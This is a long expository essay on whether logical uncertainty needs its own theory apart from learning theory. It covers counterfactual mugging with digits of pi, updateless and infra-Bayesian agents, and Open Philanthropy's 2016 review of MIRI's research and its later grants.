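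The same essay proposes that an agent should learn and update on everything that Omega holds fixed, and choose a policy in advance only for what Omega varies. Suppose a fair bit is followed by a second bit that matches it 75% of the time. Omega plays the game on the second bit, giving $2 on a 1 and asking for $1 on a 0. Always paying is worth 50 cents on average. If the first bit is 1, paying is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25 on average, but if the first bit is 0, it loses 25 cents. An agent that looks at the first bit and is willing to pay only when it is 1 therefore expects 62.5 cents. Looking helps because Omega leaves the first bit as it is when it imagines the second one being different.

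This rule covers both coins and digits but is harder to apply to digits. We can imagine a coin landing the other way while everything before the toss stays the same. If a digit of pi were different, it is unclear which other mathematical facts would stay the same.

### A deal made in ignorance

In Wei Dai's bargaining problem, one agent cares only about paperclips and another only about staples. Omega has calculated that the millionth digit of pi is odd, so it has made a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples, and put the paperclip agent in control. If the digit had been even, Omega would have made a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples, and put the staple agent in control.

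The paperclip agent checks the digit and finds that it is odd. The staple agent then asks for control of the universe. It argues that before either of them knew the digit, they would both have agreed that whoever ended up in control should hand it over. The deal would have given the paperclip agent a 1/2 chance of 10²⁰ paperclips instead of a 1/2 chance of 10¹⁰, which is ten billion times better. But if the paperclip agent hands over control now, it will get no paperclips.

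If the paperclip agent should honour a deal it would have made before it knew the millionth digit of pi, perhaps it should also honour one it would have made before it knew the first digit, or that 1 + 1 = 2. Wei Dai asks how far this should go. But if the agent is right to break the deal and keep control once it knows the digit, it is unclear whether it should have accepted the deal before it knew.

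Nesov first answered that the paperclip agent should keep control, because both agents know that the digit is odd and so there is no world with an even digit in which the paperclip agent could benefit. A coin would be different, because Nesov was willing to count both outcomes as real possibilities. Wei Dai asked whether an agent that couldn't yet calculate the digit should rewrite itself to honour the deal. Nesov then noticed that knowing the digit seems to make the agents worse off whatever it turns out to be. Before they know it, each can expect 5 × 10¹⁹ of what it wants. Once they know, one gets 10¹⁰ and the other gets nothing. Good's theorem about free information doesn't rule this out, because the theorem assumes that information affects only the agent's own choice, and here the information also destroys a deal with another agent. Nesov changed sides more than once and finally admitted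 not knowing how to make such decisions.

One commenter suggested stopping the regress at the first moment when the agent could have committed itself. For an AI, this roughly means going back to what its programmers knew when they wrote it. They knew the first digit of pi but not the millionth, so the AI should honour only deals about the millionth. This gives a definite answer, but it makes the AI's obligations depend on how many digits of pi its programmers happened to have calculated.

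An updateless agent faces a similar regress about empirical facts. Someone could ask it to honour a deal it would have made before it knew which planet it was on. It could still have worked out what that deal was worth, but no one could evaluate any deal without knowing that 1 + 1 = 2. If we go back far enough through an agent's logical knowledge, we reach a point where it could not have judged a deal, and there is no obvious place to stop before then. This supports the view that logical uncertainty needs its own theory, though it concerns which earlier beliefs an agent should act on, not how it should have formed them.

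A similar problem can arise in practice when two people building an AI together want it to pursue different goals. They could fix the weight of each person's goals now, before they know how capable the AI will be or how efficiently it could achieve each goal. Or they could let the AI set the weights later, when it knows these things and one person has less to bargain with.

### Choosing a policy before doing the sums

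A player facing a coin can spend a year working out the best policy without learning how the coin landed. With a digit of pi, working out the policy may also reveal the digit, or something related to it. The player would have to think hard enough to choose well without reaching those conclusions.

Scott Garrabrant describes the difficulty in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017). In the simple models where updateless choice is well defined, the agent knows all of logic from the start and learns only by observation. It can begin by writing a complete list of what to do after each observation, and its later selves can follow the list without thinking. An agent that is still learning mathematics can't do this, because its later selves will know theorems that it doesn't yet understand. It has to hand control to a more capable program and somehow make sure that the program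 acts on its behalf. Garrabrant compares this to the problem people face in designing an AI more powerful than themselves.

Demski proposed a partial solution in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), which uses an early stage of a logical inductor to choose the policy. Suppose that on day 30 the price of "the digit is odd" is about 50 cents. At that price, a policy of paying has an expected value of about $4,950, and the agent can adopt it before the prices reflect the actual digit. But the designer still has to choose the day, which is another form of Wei Dai's question about how much ignorance to go back to. If the day is too late, the prices already reflect the digit, and if it is too early, they may be absurd, because a logical inductor isn't guaranteed to reach sensible prices by any particular day.

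### Learning how Omega behaves

In the 2019 debate, Kosoy objected that such problems assume the player already knows how Omega responds to what the player would have done in a world that never came about. She couldn't see how any agent could learn this from experience.

She suggested letting the player make commitments in advance. Suppose Omega plays every day with a new coin, and the player can sign a binding promise to pay before each toss. On days when the player has signed, heads brings $10,000 and tails costs $100. On other days, a player who refuses to pay gets nothing either way. After a few months of trying both, any competent learner will sign every day. If Omega used a new digit of pi each day instead, and the player couldn't calculate it before signing, the player would see similar results and learn to sign. In this version, ordinary learning explains what to do in both cases.

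By 2021 Kosoy no longer needed the promise. She explained to Filan how an infra-Bayesian agent could learn to pay when the game is repeated. The agent uses a hypothesis that leaves Omega's prediction completely open, but adds that if the agent ever proves a prediction wrong, it receives an infinite reward. This sounds absurd, but nothing the agent observes will ever contradict it, because Omega is never wrong. The agent then compares the worst cases:

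- If its policy is to pay, and Omega predicts that it will refuse, there is a 1/2 chance of tails, when paying proves Omega wrong and brings the infinite reward. The worst case is therefore a correct prediction, which is worth $4,950.
- If its policy is to refuse, the worst case is again a correct prediction, which is worth nothing.

An agent that prepares for the worst therefore pays. Kosoy and Appel later found a more natural way to write the hypothesis. In their version, a wrong prediction leads to an empty set of probability distributions, which means the hypothesis rules out wrong predictions.

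The method works only if what happens to the agent doesn't depend on what it would do in a situation that has probability 0, a condition they call pseudocausality. The coin game meets this condition because tails comes up half the time. A new digit that the agent can't calculate in time should meet it too. But if the agent has already calculated that a digit is odd, a request for $100 because the digit is even has probability 0, and the method no longer gives the agent a reason to be the kind of agent that would pay. Kosoy told Filan that an agent with an attached computer could deal with the digit version "in a rather elegant way", but did not go into detail.

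Demski wanted an agent to be able to handle a mugging without first going through hundreds of them. Demski's earlier proposal, averaging decision theory, shows why the choice of training sequence matters. It picks the strategy with the best average result so far in that sequence. To decide whether to pay, the agent needs something like a probability that Omega will ask for money rather than give it, which it estimates by counting how often each has happened.

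If the designer trains the agent on a thousand different digits of pi, about half of them odd, paying earns about $4,950 on average, so the agent learns to pay. If the designer instead uses a thousand digits that are all even, paying always loses $100, and the agent learns to refuse. Gallagher called this cheating, because it breaks the condition that the agent must find the relevant cases for itself.

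Deciding which cases are relevant is the reference class problem that Boolos raised about the digits of pi. The problem also arises with physical coins, because Omega might use a coin that always lands tails, so the player has to decide which earlier tosses are relevant. Any theory of learning therefore has to meet Gallagher's condition. Neither Demski nor Kosoy had an algorithm that met it.

### The same digit every week

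An updateless agent can also keep losing money in a repeated game. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024), Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 because of a single coin toss that landed tails. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given $10,000 every week to a player who would have kept paying on tails. By the agent's starting beliefs, each week's payment is as good a deal as the first, so the agent pays forever. After a hundred weeks, it has given away $10,000 for the benefit of a world in which the coin landed heads. Demski expects readers to feel even more doubtful about paying if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

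Demski argues that updateless choice conflicts with learning. To learn about many possible worlds, an agent needs to start by giving some probability to strange ones. Suppose it initially gives probability 1/2 to a world ruled by lizards, who will richly reward it if its policy is to update in the ordinary way in every other world. Even after the updateless agent learns that it is on Earth, where there are no lizard rulers, it will refuse to pay Omega, because that policy would be rewarded in the lizard world.

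One remedy is for the agent to update after a delay. In week n, for example, it could choose the policy that looked best by its beliefs in week n/2. It would pay when Omega used a new coin, because its older beliefs still gave that coin a 50% chance of heads, but it would soon stop paying for a coin tossed in the first week. The agent has some reason to rewrite itself to stop updating, since its later choices conflict with its earlier plans. Demski answers that no longer updating would give the starting beliefs too much authority, and that an agent may reasonably trust its later beliefs more.

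Another possibility is to treat the two outcomes as parties to a bargain. Suppose the player has $500 and Omega will come five times. Instead of adding up expected gains, the player maximises the product of what they would have in the two worlds at the end:

| Times the player pays | Money if heads | Money if tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
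| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The best choice is to pay twice and then stop. Demski admits this is only a sketch. The agent in the tails world gains nothing from the arrangement, so it would have no reason to bargain unless it got something in return elsewhere.

Martín Soto, who had worked on the subject with Demski, raises further doubts in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). Soto accepts that agents should be updateless if they only want the best expected result according to their starting beliefs. But Soto argues that in a complex world, updateless agents would probably do worse on average, because they could get stuck with bad starting beliefs and would more often fail to coordinate with one another.

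These difficulties arise whether Omega uses a coin or a digit of pi, but Kosoy thinks the two cases call for different treatment. In a reply to Demski's essay, she wrote that an agent should keep to its starting beliefs when choosing policies about physics, but should learn about logic and act on what it learns. The agent she has sketched, which trains by running programs, would eventually stop paying if Omega kept using the same digit, but would pay if Omega used a new digit each time. An agent that followed her advice about physics would apparently keep paying forever over a single coin toss.

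So the leading defender of the unified view would have an agent treat a coin and a digit of pi differently when it faces the same coin or digit repeatedly. Her reason is that an agent can safely experiment with programs but not always with the physical world, rather than that logical facts could not have been otherwise. She has not yet worked out exactly when her agent would make the same choices as an updateless one.

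## What research to fund: the 2016 review of MIRI and later choices

People who think logical uncertainty needs its own theory have a reason to fund a search for one, while those who expect a theory of learning to cover it would fund learning theory instead. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, faced this choice in 2016 when it considered how much to give MIRI. According to Open Philanthropy, four of the five results MIRI submitted for review concerned logical uncertainty.

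### Why MIRI put it on the agenda

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out the agenda behind those results in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They listed logical uncertainty as one of four problems in designing an agent that reliably pursues the goals people give it. The others were how an agent should model a world that contains it, how it should make decisions, and how it can reason about a successor more intelligent than itself.

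Their safety argument was that a machine more intelligent than people would do nearly all its reasoning under logical uncertainty, because it could not work out every consequence of a plan or everything a piece of software would do. Its designers could not test it in every situation, so they would need to understand why this kind of reasoning was reliable.

Soares and Fallenstein compared the state of the field to chess before computers. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last, while chess moves do not. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which searches the tree of possible moves and works backwards from the results. Nobody could run the full search, but programmers now knew what a practical chess program had to approximate. MIRI wanted a similar description of good reasoning in general.

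The fourth problem shows why so much of this work involved formal proof. Suppose a program may replace itself with a new version only if it can prove the new version safe. The natural way to do this is to prove that the new version will act only on what it has proved, and that whatever it proves is true. If both versions use the same axioms, the program can't prove the second claim, because by a theorem of Gödel's, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

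One of the five submitted papers, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, implemented a partial solution in HOL, a logic for computer-checked proofs. Each version of the program assumes slightly more about the existence of very large sets than the version it approves. A program that starts with enough of these assumptions can approve a chain of ten replacements, or a thousand, but not an endless one.

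### What the reviewers doubted

Four technical advisers and eight outside academics took part in the review. One of the advisers was Paul Christiano, who later worked on heuristic estimators. Daniel Dewey, a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. Logical induction was still unpublished, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after MIRI presented it to them in person.

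Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains the sharpest disagreement about proof. One adviser took MIRI to believe that whatever prevents a system from obtaining proofs would also obstruct "practical robust reasoners". The adviser doubted this, because people trust their own reasoning on the basis of its track record, and a machine that used the same kind of evidence would probably avoid Gödel's problem. But the adviser thought there was "room for legitimate disagreement". Another adviser expected future systems to rely on heuristics and use logic only when it helped.

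Reviewers of *Inductive Coherence*, MIRI's paper on logical relations between claims, objected to its guarantees because the algorithm's running time grows doubly exponentially and someone who has to act early can't tell how close its current probability is to the final one. An adviser added that these guarantees had little to do with safety. A system that misses a pattern may still be perfectly safe if its uncertainty is well calibrated. MIRI's definition also allows a system to be certain of something it hasn't proved, as long as it would correct this with more computation.

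This adviser preferred to study the faults of real learning systems, such as the tendency of Q-learning, a common method of learning from rewards, to overestimate how good a situation is. Suppose two moves are both worth 0, and the program's estimate of each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the program values the position by the higher estimate, it gets 1 three quarters of the time and −1 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. A later method, double Q-learning, chooses the move with one set of estimates and values it with another, which brings the average back to 0. The adviser thought researchers could also study logical relations in a learning system, for example by testing whether the estimates of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, are coherent. If AlphaGo gives a 100% chance of winning from a position it can reach in one move, it should give the same chance from its current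 position.

The paper on unbounded delays, in which forecasters predict computations long before seeing the results, received the harshest comments. One outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two. Another found it "rather intriguing if not self-defeating" to assume unlimited computing power when studying a problem caused by a lack of computing power. The same reviewer found gaps in the proofs, which MIRI then filled with clarifications. This reviewer also asked why the simplest standard algorithm, which weights each forecaster by its past success, had not been tried.

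MIRI answered that question with the paper's coin-toss example, in which a gambler who always predicts heads can be 16.75 points ahead of a sensible forecaster after three tosses. With the usual exponential weights, the standard algorithm could give the gambler about 19 million times as much weight as the forecaster. It would then put near certainty on heads in its next thousand predictions. If the coin landed tails, it would lose almost 1,000 points, while the sensible forecaster would lose 250.

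One adviser argued in MIRI's favour that a learner can go wrong because none of its hypotheses is true, and that such errors are very hard to reason about. If the learner considers every program up to some great length, one of its hypotheses is more likely to be true, but it can no longer do the calculations. A theory of logical uncertainty might make the remaining error manageable. The adviser still thought that even a very rich set of hypotheses could subtly leave out the truth, and preferred to build systems that tolerate this. Kosoy's work on non-realizable learning has a similar aim.

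### MIRI's reply and the money

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, accepted many of the criticisms. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) wrote that advanced AI systems "will almost certainly not be logic-based". He explained that MIRI used logic because it was the main tool mathematicians had for handling claims such as "this program outputs 7", and would switch to a better tool if one appeared. He also agreed that a machine using principled probabilistic reasoning would probably not face the same problem with self-trust, but he wanted a theory that explained why. He argued that heuristics approximate something, and probably won't work well if the thing they approximate would fail.

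Soares approved of research like double Q-learning but thought other researchers would do it without MIRI. The deeper disagreement was about how hard it would be to make a powerful system safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research could change which kind of system people built first.

Like Kosoy, Soares expected one theory to cover both kinds of uncertainty, and the two disagreed mainly about where to start. In the reply, Soares described uncertainty about the physical world as uncertainty about what the laws of physics imply, plus uncertainty about where in the universe we are. Good tools for logical uncertainty would therefore "likely subsume good tools for handling empirical uncertainty". This argument is weaker for a reasoner who doesn't yet know the laws of physics, since finding them takes observation.

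Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, tentatively, that its agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It compared the reviewed work to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Kosoy's draft on optimal estimators, also among the five works reviewed, got very mixed reviews.

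Soares had predicted the lukewarm response. Before the reviews, he gave a 60% chance that outside reviewers would find *Inductive Coherence* mediocre and a 20% chance that they would find it good. MIRI also expected much the same response whether or not it had made real progress. If that was right, the overall verdict was weak evidence about the research. The specific objections can still be judged on their merits, and Kosoy herself later raised the objection about missing rates of convergence.

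Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It decided against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. The grant was still the largest MIRI had received (MIRI 2016). Open Philanthropy's reasons for the grant included doubt about its own assessment, the small number of people working on AI risk, and MIRI's early work in explaining that risk. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, was the most optimistic of the advisers.

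A year later the funder increased its support to $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy (2017) said a main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher whom others in the field considered outstanding. It was still sceptical because of most of its advisers' opinions, but it now saw a stronger case that MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records a further $2,652,500 over two years. The three grants total about $6.9 million.

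These decisions don't show that Open Philanthropy had accepted that logical uncertainty needs its own theory. A funder can pay for research that it thinks will probably fail if success would matter enough and few others would fund it.

### Where each view would put the money

If logical uncertainty needs its own theory, researchers should keep working on beliefs about sentences, self-reference and reasoning with proofs, because learning theory won't supply the results needed in these areas. The case is strongest where a single mistake can't be undone. An agent can learn to trust a calculator from its track record, but a more capable successor has no track record, and the agent may not get a second chance if it trusts the successor wrongly. A proof could give the agent a reason to trust the successor in advance.

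Learning theorists call an irreversible mistake a trap, and Kosoy treats traps as a central problem. One approach she describes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* starts from actions already known to be safe. The agent explores only those, uses what it learns to identify more safe actions, and repeats the process. A theory would then compare the agent's results with those of the best policy that uses only safe actions the agent could discover this way. If the agent has many complicated hypotheses, however, it can identify new safe actions only approximately. Metacognitive agents would reduce the danger by experimenting on programs first.

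On the unified view, most of the effort should go into learning theory. Kosoy's list of key problems begins with limits on computation, followed by guarantees that hold in the agent's actual environment, goals that concern things the agent can't observe, hypotheses that don't put the agent at the centre of the universe, and a way to recognise which systems are agents. Logical uncertainty comes up in the first two.

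One of Kosoy's main targets is an efficient prior. It should favour simple hypotheses but be rich enough to describe the real world. An agent should be able to find a nearly optimal policy for each hypothesis in a reasonable time, and learn which hypothesis is true with a good regret bound. Existing methods let an agent plan and learn this way when the world has few possible states, but a world of 100 objects, each with ten possible states, has 10¹⁰⁰. Kosoy therefore wants a language for building large models out of small parts, so the agent doesn't have to list every combination.

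Even the right form of regret bound is unclear. An agent may be slow to learn a world even if the world has a short description. Kosoy gives the example of a terminal that gives a reward only for the correct password. A 40-bit password adds only 40 bits to the description, but an agent that tries passwords one at a time needs about 550 billion attempts on average. She proposes treating the password as random information that no method could infer, and making the bound depend mainly on the part of the description that has structure.

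Kosoy lists several approaches to non-realizable learning besides infra-Bayesianism. One is to let the agent's regret grow in proportion to the distance between the truth and the agent's closest hypothesis. Another is to study whether an agent that favours simple hypotheses will learn the predictable parts of a world it can't fully describe.

Kosoy thinks today's networks may already be learning with something like the efficient prior she is looking for, but she gives the theory of deep learning lower priority. Many academics already study these networks, and a breakthrough could make AI systems more powerful before anyone knew how to make them safe. MIRI used similar criteria in 2014, when it looked for problems that few people were studying and that would help with safety in particular. Other academics' work affects where one more researcher would make the most difference, but it isn't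 a reason for a funder to ignore deep learning. The risk of a breakthrough has to be weighed against what such a theory could reveal about the systems that companies are building.

In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy also said she wants a theory covering humans and future algorithms as well as current ones. She endorsed the hypothesis that learning captures most of what we mean by thinking. Anyone who rejects that hypothesis has less reason to accept her priorities.

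In 2020, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* described a predictive theory of bounded reasoning as still missing. Such a theory would let us estimate in advance what a system with a given amount of computing power could work out. Neither programme has produced one. Logical induction gives no useful estimate of when its probabilities will become accurate, and Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds don't cover computing time.

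### The field by 2026

MIRI has since moved away from this research. Kosoy told Petillo that MIRI had turned to public outreach and policy because it believed there was too little time left to develop the theory. In 2025 Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, published a book calling for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. Kosoy did not change direction with MIRI. She argued that if governments slow AI down, somebody still has to use the extra time, and she thinks theory is the best use of it.

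She also expected dangerous AI to be several decades away, but that was before AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis and other famous conjectures in 2026. Those systems came out of deep learning, ten years into the 20 years that Open Philanthropy's advisers had in mind, so the advisers' warning about MIRI's agenda has become more pressing. The warning also applies to Kosoy's agenda, since nobody has a regret bound for the systems now in use. She answers in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that a theory can help before anyone can calculate with it, as the concepts of heat and temperature help an engineer think about engines.

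MIRI funded Kosoy's learning-theoretic research, and a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future, let her do it full-time. ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit, announced a prize for work on her agenda. Kosoy argues that the agenda has room for more researchers because they could work on many of its problems in parallel. The Alignment Research Center continues to study how to estimate a network's behaviour from its structure.

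Governments now fund related theory too. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, an international research fund. The institute organised the fund's research agenda largely by discipline, with headings for learning theory and computational complexity theory but none for logical uncertainty. A researcher could still propose work on logical uncertainty under either heading.

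### Projects worth doing on either view

The most informative project to fund, whichever view the funder holds, would be to prove a regret bound for an agent with an attached computer, stating exactly what the agent assumes about how programs' outputs are related. The unified view would gain a good deal of support if very weak assumptions were enough. If every useful bound required most of the rules of logic, defenders of the separate view could point to principles that the agent had to assume rather than learn.

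Market methods with limits on observation and computing time would also help both sides. A fast version of Appel and Kosoy's market would remove a major weakness of logical induction and give Kosoy's agents a practical way to learn.

Experiments on confidence have become much cheaper, because researchers can now draw conjectures at random, ask a model how probable each one is, and have AI systems settle many of the conjectures soon afterwards. They could also test whether the model's probabilities for related conjectures are consistent, and whether training it to make them consistent improves its predictions. If that training helps, logical relations are a useful source of feedback even for a system that learned everything else from examples.

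AI systems can also take over part of the theoretical work by searching for a proof of a proposed regret bound, and a proof checker can verify any proof they find. But a valid proof doesn't show that regret was defined well. A bound that leaves out the time an agent spends thinking could be proved and still be useless to an agent with a deadline. Soares and Fallenstein warned in 2014 against delegating a task before understanding exactly what it is, which suggests that human researchers should spend more of their time on definitions.

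Further theorems about what a reasoner will believe given unlimited time are harder to justify on both views. They may clarify what good reasoning is, as Soares hoped, but the 2016 reviewers, ARCHES and Kosoy were all concerned with what a reasoner can do in limited time. The case for funding work on chains of self-approving programs depends more on the view that logical uncertainty needs its own theory, and on whether anyone will build systems that require a proof before they change themselves.
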